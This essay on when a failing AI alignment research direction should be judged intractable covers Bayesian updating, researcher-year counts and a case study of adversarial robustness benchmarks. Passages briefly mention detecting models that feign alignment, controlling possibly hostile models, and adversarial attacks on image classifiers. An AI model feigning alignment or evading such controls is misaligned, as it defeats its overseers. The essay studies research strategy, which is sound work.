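# When Sustained Failure Shows That an Alignment Research Direction Is Intractable

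## What has to be decided, and what failure can mean

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of the field consists of open problems, and researchers have worked on several of them for years without finding a solution. Anyone who leads or funds such work eventually has to decide whether to continue it. That decision is hard when a line of work has used many researcher-years and has little to show for them. A researcher-year, the usual measure of effort, is one full-time researcher working for one year.

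Mechanistic interpretability is an example. Researchers in this area try to reverse-engineer neural networks by finding the internal parts responsible for a behaviour and explaining how they produce it. Two assessments of its record, published in spring 2025, gave opposite advice. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged companies to put more into it and said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable way of diagnosing problems inside advanced models within five to ten years. A month later, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) called the returns on more than a decade of effort "roughly nonexistent" and recommended scaling the work down and assuming that it will not succeed.

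The two drew on much the same history, and both discuss sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that researchers train to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", hoping that each will match a concept humans recognise. Amodei considered the 30 million features that Anthropic had found in one of its models a significant step forward, though he granted that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. AI Frontiers pointed to a test in which the technique did worse than a simple baseline. The record alone does not settle what to do, because much depends on what exactly has failed and how surprising the failure is.

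### Problem, approach and direction

A problem is the question researchers want to answer, or the capability they want to build, whatever method they use. An approach is one method of attacking a problem. A research direction is a family of related approaches that address one problem and that an organisation funds and staffs as a unit.

The work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team shows why "problem", "approach" and "direction" need to be kept separate. The team's problem was to work out which concepts a language model uses internally. Sparse autoencoders were one approach to that problem. The direction was mechanistic interpretability, which also includes tracing circuits and visualising what single neurons respond to. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which are basic classifiers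 fitted directly to a model's internal activity. The team cut back its research on the autoencoders but did not give up the problem, and Smith and colleagues still described interpreting the concepts inside a model as crucial.

Many research agendas can address the same problem. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 24 that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values, and six on corrigibility, the property of accepting shutdown and correction. If one of the 24 fails, the other 23 may still be viable. Economists have formal models of the resulting ambiguity. In Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), for example, a solver who has not succeeded cannot tell whether the approach is bad or the problem is hard.

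### Three uses of "intractable"

Tractability is how much progress on a problem one more unit of effort will probably produce. People who call a problem intractable may mean one of three things, which justify different decisions: that nobody can solve it at all, that nobody can solve it in time, or that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

If a problem is impossible, everyone should stop working on it permanently. But a record of failure cannot establish impossibility without an argument about the problem itself. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that explaining a frontier model in full would require too much compression. The model's weights fill terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte, a ratio of about a billion to one. If anyone could compress the model's behaviour that far, engineers could probably have built a much smaller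 model in the first place. This argument has some force against a complete and succinct explanation but much less against a partial one, and Smith and colleagues think a decent approximation might be enough to detect a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Arguments of this kind usually rule out the goal as stated but not a weaker version of it, so it often makes sense to restate the goal before abandoning the research.

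People working on a failing project can't easily tell whether their problem is very hard or impossible. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a scale of difficulty that runs from the steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an open question in computer science. It argues that researchers have little evidence against alignment being as hard as Apollo. A small team could work on a problem that hard for years without solving it, even if a national effort could succeed.

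Calling a research direction "too slow" means that it will not succeed before some deadline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment theory for most of its history, gave slow progress as part of its reason for moving its main effort away from a research programme it had begun in 2017. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the arrival of very capable AI sets a deadline for the field, and a project that moves slowly enough is worth abandoning for one with a real chance of finishing. MIRI (2024) later extended the judgment to the whole field, writing that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and turned to informing policymakers and the public.

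Judging a research direction "too slow" is a reason to stop only if more effort would not speed it up enough. Amodei also sees a race, and worries that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well before his five to ten years are up. He wants more people and money put into the work because he thinks they would speed it up. Slow progress can also be a reason to pause, when the pace depends on something that is not yet available. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends waiting in areas where today's models offer only very poor ways of testing progress, and returning when the models have improved.

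"Worth less than the alternatives" is the mildest claim, and it usually supports reducing work on a direction. The same Google DeepMind essay says its team cannot rule out that ambitious interpretability, meaning near-complete reverse-engineering, would work with time and investment. It claims only that one more researcher would probably achieve more on something else. On this view, some people should continue the work, but fewer than before.

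A direction can lose such a comparison without having failed, for example because the problem it addresses is getting easier. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to fund machine-learning research for its Safeguarded AI programme, and its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single grant of £18 million for the whole agenda. ARIA (2025) later explained that it had dropped the plan because the programme's leaders had come to expect that ordinary progress in frontier models would soon supply many of the capabilities they had meant to pay for.

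In the strict sense, a problem is intractable when it is so hard that no feasible amount of effort is likely to solve it in the time available, with impossibility as the extreme case. A direction that is worth less than its rivals may still be tractable, and calling it intractable could discourage people who have different alternatives.

### Why an effort can fail

At least six explanations compete whenever a long effort has produced little, and each calls for a different response.

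| Explanation | What happened | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | The team stopped, or took stock, before success was likely | Continue, or stop without drawing a conclusion |
| Poor execution | The team carried out a sound method badly | Try the method again, properly |
| Wrong approach | The method could never have worked | Drop the approach and keep the problem |
| Missing tool | The method needs a tool, a model capability or a result that does not exist yet | Pause, and write down what would restart the work |
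| Hard problem | Progress is possible but costs more than anyone can pay in the time available | Stop, or spend much more if that would help |
| Impossible problem | No method can work | Stop, and look for a weaker goal |

Only the last two rows describe the problem itself. The other four describe what people did about it, or when they did it.

Evaluators of social programmes have dealt with this for decades. Chen warns that a finding of failure alone leaves open whether the theory behind a programme was wrong, staff implemented it badly, the dose was too weak, or the measurement was too blunt to detect an effect. *Essence of program theory* gives the example of a programme that hands out apples to improve health. If health does not improve, perhaps apples do nothing, but it may also be that nobody ate them, or that they were too small or unripe. In *Acceptance Remarks*, Brown (2020) repeats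 a shorter list from the evaluation researcher Peter Rossi: misunderstanding the problem, designing the wrong intervention, and implementing a good one poorly. None of these lists includes a missing tool, but *Perspectives on Negative Research Results in Pervasive Computing* (2022) does, naming "being ahead of time" alongside a wrong hypothesis among the ways a study can go wrong at the outset.

Even when a failure is well documented, it can be impossible to tell what caused it. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021) describes a review of 44 drug programmes that Pfizer had taken into Phase 2, the stage at which a drug first has to show that it works in patients. In 43% of them, the reviewers could not tell whether the trial had adequately tested the drug's mechanism, because the drug might not have reached its target in the body or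 acted on it strongly enough. Pfizer therefore learned very little from these expensive programmes about whether the ideas behind them were right. The company at least had trial data to review. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, could not say whether the 2017 programme had failed because of poor implementation, a hard domain or a flawed theory.

### What failure does to the odds

Failure still counts for something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. The prior is the probability given to a claim before taking some piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* gives, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood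 ratio. For a failed research direction this becomes:

posterior odds of tractable = prior odds of tractable × P(failure if tractable) ÷ P(failure if intractable)

If the direction is tractable, the chance of failure is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance that this much effort would have succeeded by now. If it is intractable, the chance of failure is close to 1. The failure therefore multiplies the odds that the direction is tractable by about 1 − *s*.

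Suppose a funder starts at even odds that a direction is tractable. Two researchers work on it for a year without a breakthrough, when they would have had only a 10% chance of one even if the direction were tractable. The odds of tractability fall from 1 to 0.9, and the probability from 50% to about 47%. If instead a large team had worked for years and would have had an 80% chance, its failure would lower the odds to 0.2 and the probability to about 17%. The lack of a breakthrough is strong evidence against tractability only if a tractable direction would probably have produced one by then. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* gives the everyday example of a bus line with frequent service, where half an hour without a bus is good evidence that the line is not running, but a minute without one is hardly any.

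In practice, *s* is hard to estimate because it has to allow for poor execution and missing tools, which the team may not know about. The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, went badly for this reason. Ships listened for a month for the acoustic beacons on the plane's two recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) later put the chance of hearing a beacon within 1,730 metres at 0.77, allowing for damage in the crash, and so multiplied the probability of every location the ships had covered by 0.23. The wreck was in the covered area. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal, and Stone and colleagues concluded that both had probably failed. If so, the chance of detection was zero, the right multiplier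 was 1, and the silence was no evidence of where the plane lay. Search teams found the wreck in April 2011, after a week of using sonar. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) observes that they would not have found it had they treated the area as already searched.

Stone and colleagues were more cautious about the first six days, when aircraft had looked for floating debris and seen none. They put the probability that the air search had been ineffective, for reasons unknown to them, at 0.7, so its failure could cut the weight on any location by at most 30%. If a funder applies the same discount, the large team's chance of success falls from 80% to 24%, and the posterior is 43% instead of 17%. Some discount is nearly always right, though one this large would be hard to defend for a team with a good record.

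Smith and colleagues reasoned in much this way about sparse autoencoders, without the arithmetic. No single negative result changed their view much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited the technique, but the number of bad comparisons did. They argued that if the technique were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where it beats simple baselines, which amounts to claiming that *s* was high. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later reported that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known in advance. A method that works ought to do well on such a test, so the result is strong evidence against the approach as it stands. It is much weaker evidence that the problem is intractable, since other approaches might recover the features this one missed.

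### The cost of each mistake

A funder can waste researcher-years by continuing a hopeless direction, or lose the results of a workable one by dropping it, and may never discover the second error. Statisticians who design drug trials set limits on both errors before a trial begins. *Multistage designs for phase II clinical trials* describes the two errors in cancer research as sending a useless treatment on to a larger trial and abandoning a useful one. It says that investigators often consider abandoning a useful treatment the less important error.

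Alignment funders probably should not rank wrongly continuing a direction and wrongly closing one in the same way. If a direction continues, its further results can expose the mistake, but the mistake of closing one tends to stay hidden because the work stops and the staff move on. On the other hand, alignment researchers are scarce and the deadline may be close. When MIRI wound down its 2017 programme, some of its staff still hoped to rescue it, and the institute noted that a rescue would take time away from finding a better plan.

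The decision also depends on how many others are working on the problem. If a direction has a 17% chance of being tractable, it may be reasonable to keep two people on one of the six agendas for corrigibility, but unreasonable to keep thirty on one of the 24 for specifying human values.

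## Counting the effort that has gone in

The odds calculation requires *s*, the chance that a tractable direction would have succeeded by now, and *s* depends heavily on how much work people have already done. Organisations seldom publish how much they have done, so a funder usually has to estimate it from staff lists and guesswork. The low and high estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

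### From headcount to researcher-years

Effort on a research direction can be measured in researcher-years. Each year's effort is the number of people who worked on the direction multiplied by the average share of their time they spent on it, and the total is the sum over all the years. Two people who spend half their time on it for three years contribute three researcher-years.

That total then needs correcting. Newcomers usually get less done than experienced researchers, so a funder may want to count a newcomer's year as half a year. Duplication also lowers the total. If two teams unknowingly spend a researcher-year each on the same experiment, they have explored about one researcher-year's worth of ideas. Unpublished work raises the total, because company teams keep some results private and people who try an idea for a few months and give up rarely write about it.

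Even the headcount is less certain than it looks. The most complete recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), took its numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and describes the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess. It also assumes, for convenience, that every organisation has been its present size since it opened. It lists Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, with 30 safety researchers, which gives 480 researcher-years by the end of 2025. If the team had instead grown steadily from one person to 30, the total would be 248, about half as many.

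### How many people work on alignment

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety research, a category somewhat wider than alignment, had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300. The fitted growth rate is 21% a year, close to the 20% in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*.

Readers of the growth analysis thought its estimates were too high for the early years and too low for the latest. One who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, rather than the estimated 50 or so, and the author agreed that 50 was too many. Another noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, perhaps because the author learned of researchers only after they had been working for some time. If that pattern holds, the 2025 count could be 50 to 100% too low. This probably overstates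 the problem, since part of the upward revision comes from the new assumption of constant size. But the count also leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time and the research that AI systems now do.

If the headcount for the whole field rose by 21% every year to reach 604 in 2025, researchers have put in roughly 3,300 researcher-years since 2010, 46% of them in the last three years. Correcting the early headcounts downward and the recent ones upward would raise that share.

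The *Shallow Review* is the best source available on single agendas. For most of them, it gives a range of full-time equivalents and lists some of the year's outputs.

| Research agenda | Full-time researchers | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Safeguards around deployed models, such as filters and monitors | 100+ | 6 |
| Sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
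| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Extracting latent knowledge, or what a model knows but does not say | 20–40 | 9 |
| Control, or getting safe work out of models that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
| Heuristic explanations, a mathematical approach to predicting a network's behaviour | 1–10 | 5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents | 3 | 6 |

The rows can't be added together because one person may appear in several. The reviewers worked from public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and say they are not specialists in most of the subjects. Some ranges are so wide that they give little more than an order of magnitude.

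The growth analysis gives each organisation a single category to avoid double counting, but this can misstate how many people work on a given research direction. Its total of 122 researchers at interpretability organisations includes all 40 at Anthropic, whatever they work on, and nobody from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Measuring the effort behind a particular direction requires counting the individual researchers who worked on it.

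### Why dates and paper counts mislead

Ten years without a solution could mean a thorough search or a very small one, depending on how many people worked on the problem. Three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda for ten years would put in 30 researcher-years. A group of 150, the middle of the range for reverse engineering, would do the same amount of work in about ten weeks.

Papers are easier to count than people, but they are a poor measure of effort. The *Shallow Review* lists six outputs each for safeguards, which has more than 100 researchers, and the learning-theoretic agenda, which has three. Companies do much of the work on safeguards, and they can improve a filter without publishing anything. The lists also count some papers more than once. Two of the 57 entries under red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) appear there twice, and others appear under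 more than one agenda.

Growth in the number of papers can also reflect a more thorough search. The review had about 200 links in its 2023 edition, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The field grew by far less than the roughly 170% increase in links between the last two editions, and the reviewers say they searched harder.

A more serious difficulty is that papers on one idea tend to succeed or fail together. Many of the 44 outputs under sparse coding are variations on the sparse autoencoder, or tests and applications of it. If the basic method has a flaw, most of them share it, and their disappointing results should count as far fewer than 44 independent attempts to find the concepts inside a model. The same goes for adversarial robustness, where a very large literature has produced few lasting defences.

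### A worked count

One example is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, described the problem at the end of 2021, so a count can reasonably begin in 2022. Nobody has published yearly headcounts for the agenda, so the calculation here starts from the review's range of 20 to 40 people in 2025 and assumes that the agenda grew as fast as the field, at 21% a year. The corrections in the middle rows are judgments, chosen to show how much such corrections change the result.

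| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2025 | 20 | 40 |
| Sum for 2022 to 2025 | 61 | 123 |
| Share of time on this problem | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Skill | × 0.75 | × 1 |
| Duplication | × 0.75 | × 1 |
| People the estimate missed | × 1 | × 2 |
| Researcher-years | 17 | 246 |

The low estimate counts only half of each researcher's time because the agenda overlaps with its neighbours: two of its nine listed outputs also appear under lie detection. It then applies a factor of 0.75, on the assumption that half the researchers are newcomers, who count at half weight. That share is plausible because, if the field really did double between 2022 and 2025, at least half of the people in it had arrived within the last three years. The low estimate also excludes a quarter of the work as repetition. The high estimate makes none of these deductions and uses the most pessimistic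 assumption about undercounting, that the true number is twice the published one.

Suppose that, if the problem is tractable, each researcher-year has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With 17 researcher-years, the chance of success by now would be 16%, so a funder who started at even odds and has seen no breakthrough should still think the problem 46% likely to be tractable. With 246 researcher-years, the chance of success would be 92%, and the same funder should think the problem only 8% likely to be tractable. It makes sense to work out the decision under both the low and the high count, and to spend time on a better count only if the two decisions differ.

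The count depends just as much on how narrowly the funder defines the problem. ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and few of the 20 to 40 people were trying to meet that standard. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists four researchers at ARC. Over four years, that is 16 researcher-years, before subtracting time they spent on other things. A funder should use roughly that figure to judge whether the worst-case problem is intractable, and a larger one to judge whether probes can catch a lying model.

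### Whether effort adds up

All of these sums treat ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks this is wrong for alignment. He says researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time, and he sees little sign that the field's leading researchers stack. Each new researcher with a strong idea of how to solve the problem tends to start a new research direction. Assistants and good support might double that person's speed, but a second researcher with a strong idea seldom speeds up the first. Soares says he tried several ways to get such people to lead work on the same approach, and failed.

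He offers a deliberately crude model in which every visionary's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. The field would then need 30 years whether it had one visionary or a hundred. He grants that real approaches would take different amounts of time, so extra people help a little by raising the chance that somebody is pursuing a short one.

Suppose each approach takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, so that one approach takes 30 years on average. If *n* people start at once on *n* separate approaches, the expected wait for the first success is 10 + 40 ÷ (*n* + 1) years, which is 18 years for four people and 14 for nine. The wait can't fall below 10 years, however many people take part. If people could instead divide the work on a single 30-year approach perfectly, four would finish it in seven and a half years and nine in a little over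 three.

After eight years, nine people on separate approaches have put in 72 researcher-years. In the model, none of them could have succeeded yet, so *s* is zero and their failure is no evidence at all. Someone who simply adds up the effort would wrongly conclude that the problem is much harder than expected, because the job should have taken only 30 researcher-years. By year 18, the chance that at least one of the nine would have finished is 87%, so continued failure is strong evidence against the assumption that these approaches work.

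Critics of this view reply that it describes only part of the field. Several groups work on mechanistic interpretability and on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models that outperform their supervisors, and both areas have grown by adding people who build on each other's results. Better AI models should also make more of the work experimental, and experiments are easier to divide among researchers than intuitions are. The critics also suggest that if a lone visionary has spent years failing to persuade anyone else to join, the direction may not be very productive.

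The *Shallow Review* quotes Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, recalling a decade in which research partnerships began with a common project and slowly drifted apart. Then, over one spring and the following weeks, Demski and several colleagues found that their separate explorations had led them to the same area. So theorists may eventually build on each other's work, after a long period in which they do not.

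Soares is probably right about research that depends on one person's unusual way of seeing the problem, and much less right about training and testing sparse autoencoders. For theoretical directions, the total researcher-years and the longest time anyone has kept working on one approach are both worth recording. If a large total is made up of short efforts, the later stages of every approach may be unexplored.

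### Whether it is still early

Another reply to pessimists is that progress has been poor, but nobody should have expected more. Until recently the field was tiny, and most hard scientific problems have taken far more people far longer. On this argument, *s* was always small, so failure so far should hardly change anyone's view.

About 3,300 researcher-years have gone into AI safety since 2010. The Human Genome Project would have used nearly as many in one year if all of its roughly 3,000 researchers had worked on it full time. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, though that figure covers its whole workforce and not just its scientists. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* took the figures for both projects from a chatbot with web search, and drew the hopeful conclusion that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

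The comparison relies on projects that succeeded and whose work managers could divide. Twenty centres can sequence a genome at once, but Soares says alignment research can't be split up that way. The same list includes Newton working out universal gravitation alone. Anyone who expects alignment to resemble gravitation will not think that a shortage of people explains the lack of progress, and may worry that many newcomers would end up working on whatever is easiest to measure.

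The argument also gets weaker every year. By the same arithmetic, the field put in about 1,500 researcher-years between 2023 and 2025, compared with 1,800 in the previous 13 years. Someone who excused the field's record in 2022 because so little work had been done should have been noticeably less willing to excuse it by the end of 2025. And because the argument is about the field as a whole, it doesn't excuse a direction that has had plenty of people. It applies far better to the learning-theoretic agenda, with three researchers, than to sparse coding, with 50 to 100.

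### Effort on the wrong questions

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the harsher complaint that most of the effort went into questions researchers chose because they were easy. Wentworth compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Two imaginary graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge, and soon has small but tangible results. He continues, and funders keep paying because they can see results far more easily than they can tell whether the results matter. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on the easier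 questions. Wentworth adds that newcomers who glimpse the hard part of a problem but see no way to start on it often return to an easier version without quite noticing. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist.

If this is right, only a small fraction of the total effort has gone into the hard core of alignment. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists eight researchers at organisations still active in agent foundations, the theory of what agents and goals are. Adding ARC's four makes 12 out of 604, or 2%. Counting only theorists is stricter than Wentworth's test, which allows that people outside theory can make progress too, but it shows how far the count could fall. Twenty years of disappointment in "alignment" would then be very weak evidence about the core problems, because hardly anyone had been working on them.

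*The Field of AI Alignment* assumes its central claim, that most researchers are looking in the wrong place, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. It also concedes that the easy questions may be the right ones. Later reviewers challenged both points. One replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability, and that most of the essay expresses a taste for physics-style research. The same reviewer agreed with another researcher, Leo Gao, that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer found the account of turning away from hard problems insightful but doubted that alignment research has to aim at one big problem, since people can do great work by following well-developed curiosity.

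These replies lead to different counts. If researchers were right to start with tractable questions, their time belongs in the total, although their work tests the hard problem only as far as the easier results apply to it. If a few people produce nearly everything of value, a funder should count those people and mostly ignore the rest. If the aim is general understanding, one researcher-year may advance several problems, and assigning it to a single direction understates the effort that went into the others.

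In Wentworth's story, Alice's months on ELK produce no paper and probably don't appear in a staff list, so the hardest problems may have had more attempts than are recorded. Ten people like Alice, working three months each, would add two and a half researcher-years to the total, but none of them would have got further into the problem than one person can in three months.

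## Measuring progress: the case of adversarial robustness

Counting researcher-years is of little use without measuring what they produced. So far, the odds calculation has counted everything short of a breakthrough as failure, so it doesn't distinguish a direction that is halfway to its goal from one that has made no progress. Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail, is a good case for working out what partial progress is worth. Many researchers have worked on it for more than a decade, and for one version of the problem they have comparable scores going back to 2018.

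### Progress short of a solution

Progress is easiest to recognise when scores rise on a fixed test. A rising score is weak evidence of progress if the test has become easier or is too loosely related to the real goal. The second problem is the usual worry about proxy tasks in interpretability.

Researchers can also solve one part of a problem completely. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a case from machine unlearning, which originally meant making a model behave as if it had never seen a single training example. Exact solutions to that problem exist for ordinary classifiers. They are less useful now because developers of language models want to remove entire topics, such as dangerous knowledge about bioweapons, and nobody can define that goal in terms of particular training examples.

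It also helps to know the exact obstacle, because later attempts can then target it. An explanation of why methods keep failing is even more valuable if it makes predictions that others can test. In the 2019 keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, advised colleagues to measure progress by how much they learn rather than how much robustness they gain. Carlini identified a new lesson from each of several rounds of failed defences between 2016 and 2018, but the slides show only question marks for 2019.

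This standard is easy to meet, since people learn something from almost any failure. A stricter version would count a lesson only if it changed what people did next.

### What early failures predict

Funders would like to know early whether a string of failures is likely to lead to success. Yin, Wang and colleagues studied this question in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (*Nature*, 2019), using records of 776,721 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, 58,111 start-up companies and 170,350 terrorist attacks. They counted an attempt as a success if the application was funded, the company went public or sold for a high price, or the attack killed at least one person.

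Those who eventually succeeded and those who never did made first attempts of about equal quality and failed about the same number of times. But those who eventually succeeded had usually improved by their second attempt, although among grant applicants this improvement was too small to rule out chance. The time between their failures also shrank, roughly in proportion to *n*^(−γ), where *n* is the number of failures so far and γ lies between 0 and 1. In the other group, neither quality nor speed improved.

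Yin and colleagues explain the split with a simple model. Each attempt consists of many components, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each component, a person either makes a new version or reuses the best one from the last *k* attempts. If *k* is below a threshold, good versions get lost almost as fast as they appear, and quality stalls. Just above the threshold, good versions accumulate. Two people with nearly the same habits can therefore end up with very different results. In the model, the person who stalls also does more work, because much of it goes into replacing components that were already good.

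The timing of grant applicants' first three failures predicted eventual success with an AUC of nearly 0.7. Given one eventual winner and one non-winner picked at random, the prediction ranks the winner higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a score on the non-winners' side of the midpoint multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. That would lower a 50% chance of success to about 35%, which is useful to know but is a poor reason to stop on its own.

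A limit of the study that matters more for research is that all three tasks were possible. The National Institutes of Health fund some applicants every year, so an applicant who stalls provides some evidence about how they learn, but none about whether anyone can win a grant. The same pattern in a research direction can help distinguish a team that is learning from one that is not, but it cannot show that the problem is intractable.

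### The image-classifier problem

More than a decade ago, researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. The standard version of the problem uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, horses and ships. Each picture is 32 pixels square, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker may change each number by at most 8, a limit that researchers write as 8/255.

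A model's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. One ordinary network that classifies about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly has a robust accuracy of zero. Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack might lower it.

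A real attacker has no reason to respect the limit of 8. Researchers adopted it because it gave them a precise problem, and because a model that fails under this restriction won't be secure without it.

### Defences that did not last

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, reported that the three main machine-learning conferences had each recently received 50 to 100 papers proposing defences, or 150 to 300 a year in total. If each paper took one person six months, as in Carlini's example, that is 75 to 150 researcher-years of work annually. Researchers often resubmit rejected papers, which would lower the figure, but most papers have several contributors, which would raise it. Even so, the effort was large for its time, given that the whole field of technical AI safety had about 300 full-time researchers in 2022.

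Most of the defences failed when researchers re-tested them. In 2018, Carlini and two colleagues examined the defences presented at one leading conference and found that the vast majority added no real robustness. Two years later, Carlini and a partly different team chose 13 newer defences that looked interesting, expecting to find that the field had undeniably improved, but all 13 failed. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises two further re-evaluations. In 2020, another team re-tested more than 50 defended models and obtained lower scores than originally reported for all but one, often by over ten percentage points. In 2025, researchers overturned the results of a newer family of defences, which use a generative model to clean each image before it is classified.

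In 2020, Carlini found that researchers had become better at testing their defences. In ten of the 13 papers, they had seriously tried to break their own defence, which had been rare before. But the defences failed for essentially the same reasons as the earlier ones, even though the researchers argued at length that they had avoided those mistakes. They had heard the lesson of 2018 but could not act on it. They look much like the stalled group in the study of repeated failure, who kept producing new versions without getting better.

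Carlini blames the difficulty of testing a defence properly, a shortage of reviewers who know how to do it, and a bad incentive. A researcher who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences seldom accept negative results. If this is right, the hundreds of defence papers include far fewer sound attempts at the problem, and most of their failures should lower a funder's estimate of tractability only a little.

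### The scores since 2018

One approach that did last is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images while the network is learning and teaches it to classify the attacked versions correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks the resulting models under a fixed set of attacks and lowers a model's score if anyone finds a stronger attack. One entry's score has fallen from 75.28% to 73.10% for this reason.

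The table lists the best model published each year. The figures up to 2024 come from the leaderboard. The 2025 figure comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, who used the same attacks.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
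| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 91.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| 2025 | 75.0% | 95.8% |

The 2025 figure still appears to be the record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, when all 98 models listed for this test dated from 2018 to 2024.

A rise from 44% to 75% is real progress, and accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose over the same period. But progress has slowed sharply. The best score rose by about 11 points a year from 2018 to 2020, and by less than two points a year from 2020 to 2025.

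The slowdown helps to decide between two explanations of the field's troubles. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lack of progress largely to bad practice, because researchers chased benchmark numbers without testing rigorously. On that view, progress should have sped up once the field got a reliable common test in 2020, but it slowed down. This doesn't refute the explanation, since returns often diminish as a score rises, but it suggests that bad practice explains the worthless defences better than it explains the slow progress of the good ones.

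Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures, which the leaderboard does not make obvious. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust models get 93.65% of these pictures right on average, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5%. The robust models therefore make about 13 times as many mistakes. Some of the accuracy gap comes from differences in design, since across all 98 models it averages 12.0 percentage points against the best ordinary model but 7.6 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

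### A limit on the score

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether the field simply needed more computing power. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β + *E*

Here the loss measures how badly the network does under attack, *N* is the network's number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but *E* stays the same, so the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%.

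Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. In this small test, people also reached only about 90% accuracy, because the attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted. A model that scored 100% would give some pictures labels that most people would consider wrong. The benchmark as stated is therefore impossible to solve, for a reason unrelated to neural networks. The researchers recommend changing its rules to require that attacks leave the picture recognisable.

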